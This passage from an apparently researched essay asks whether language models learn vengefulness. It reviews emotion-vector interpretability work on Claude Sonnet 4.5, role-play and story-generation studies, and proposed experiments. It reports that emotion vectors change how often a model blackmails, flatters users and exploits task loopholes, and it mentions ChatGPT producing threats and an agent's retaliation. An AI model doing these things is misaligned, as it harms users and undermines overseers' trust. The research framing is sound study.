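Another approach is to look for something like vengefulness in a model's internal activity. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, searched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for representations of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they had the model write 1,200 one-paragraph stories in which a character feels it, and recorded the model's activity as it processed them. They then calculated a vector for each emotion much as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did for "evil", except that they subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns common in unemotional text. The vectors responded to situations as well as to words. When a user wrote that a coworker had taken credit for his project and got promoted for it, the anger vector became more active, although the message never mentioned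 anger. The "loving" vector also became more active, as it did in all twelve such situations the researchers tried. They link this to the assistant's habit of answering with sympathy.

To test whether the vectors affect what the model chooses, the researchers had it choose between pairs of activities and rated each activity the way chess players are rated. They then added an emotion vector to the model's activations while it read about some of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, a 303-point drop means that an activity the model had chosen half the time over an equally rated one would now be chosen about 15% of the time.

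When the researchers added the hostile vector to the description of an activity, the model avoided that activity. This doesn't mean the vector made the model want to hurt anyone. They also report that emotion vectors affect how often the model commits blackmail, flatters users and exploits loopholes in its tasks. A model can do all of these without having been wronged, so they don't test retaliation. A direct test would be to add a vengefulness vector while the model plays the hidden-punishment game proposed earlier, then check whether its vindictive spending rises.

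Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the words the model is processing, and don't by themselves track how the assistant feels. They therefore don't seem to work like a lasting mood. A grudge would have to come from the model looking back at what the other person said earlier in the conversation, which fits the way ChatGPT became ruder as the parking arguments went on.

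The researchers used stories because they needed many passages in which they knew what the character was feeling, so this choice also does not show that the model learned about anger from fiction.

### Weak villains and peaceful plots

If models had absorbed a taste for revenge from fiction, one might expect it to appear in the fiction they write. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested how well models play characters of different kinds. They chose 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, and told each model that it was an expert actor playing the part. Another language model looked for places where the performance didn't fit the character and rated how serious each one was, from 1 to 5. The score for a performance was

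score = 5 − 0.5 × total severity − 0.1 × worst single lapse + 0.15 × number of turns

A model that spoke four times and made one lapse of severity 3 would score 5 − 1.5 − 0.3 + 0.6, or 3.8.

| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains, such as King Joffrey in *Game of Thrones* | 2.62 |

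The largest drop came between flawed good characters and egoists, so models seem to have trouble portraying selfishness even without cruelty. They did worst with traits such as deceit and manipulation, and often replaced a villain's scheming with open aggression. A model playing the Count of Monte Cristo might therefore shout at his enemies instead of gaining their trust to carry out his revenge.

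But many avengers aren't villains. The Count of Monte Cristo would probably belong among the flawed but good characters, whom the models played almost as well as the wholly good ones. The study is better evidence that models are bad at portraying patient deception than that they are bad at portraying revenge. The judge was also a language model, and may have been similarly bad at recognising a well-played villain.

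Models also seem to avoid serious conflict when they choose the plot. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had GPT-4o mini write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. Each prompt asked only for a 1,500-word "potential" story of a given nationality, such as American, Norwegian or Ghanaian. In nearly all the stories, someone who lives in or returns to a small town finds that people have lost touch with their traditions, and puts things right by organising a community event.

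Some of the stories have an obvious target for revenge, such as a developer who wants to knock down the old buildings. In the typical story, the heroine responds by holding a festival, and the town recovers its pride. In a revenge plot like those of Dumas, she would buy up the developer's debts instead. Rettberg and Wigers found that the model played down tension and sanitized real conflicts, including in stories about countries at war.

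These stories poorly reflect GPT-4o mini's training text, which must have included a great many murders and feuds. They are also a poor test of what the model can write, since nobody asked it for a revenge story. The finding applies to one small model and one very open prompt, but it does make it unlikely that revenge was that model's default plot.

### Whether post-training removes the lesson or hides it

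Post-training is the obvious explanation for such peaceful stories, but neither study of fiction tested it by comparing an assistant with its base model. In the Qwen experiment, post-trained models opened with larger contributions to the group than base models did, which is evidence that post-training makes models gentler. Villains may also be hard for models to play because they have few examples to learn from. Only 2.6% of the characters in the full collection that Yi and colleagues drew from were villains.

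Much of what models learn about retaliation survives post-training. ChatGPT could produce threats after a few turns of somebody else's quarrel, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could write 1,200 stories about an angry character. If the matplotlib agent acted alone, a page of plain English was enough to bring out behaviour that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to produce on their own websites, according to Shambaugh.

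In the villain experiment, models played villains badly even when told to act the part. If post-training only stopped models from expressing what they know, that instruction should have been enough. Post-training may have damaged the skill as well as discouraged its use. Or the instruction may be too weak, and a long hostile conversation may work better than a single sentence at the start.

We can't tell from any of this whether the models ever learned that revenge is right or satisfying, because a model can predict a threat without approving of it. Post-training can hide approval only if the models learned it in pretraining, and no one has measured whether they did.

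Researchers could test for hidden approval of revenge by measuring how quickly it returns after post-training. They could continue post-training two models from the experiment proposed earlier, one trained on rewarded revenge and one on settlements, until neither punishes in secret. They would then train both on the same small set of examples of an assistant getting even. If the revenge-trained model began punishing after 20 examples and the other needed 200, post-training had probably suppressed the approval without removing it. But the revenge-trained model might also be easier to correct, like the one that Tice and colleagues trained on bad examples throughout pretraining.
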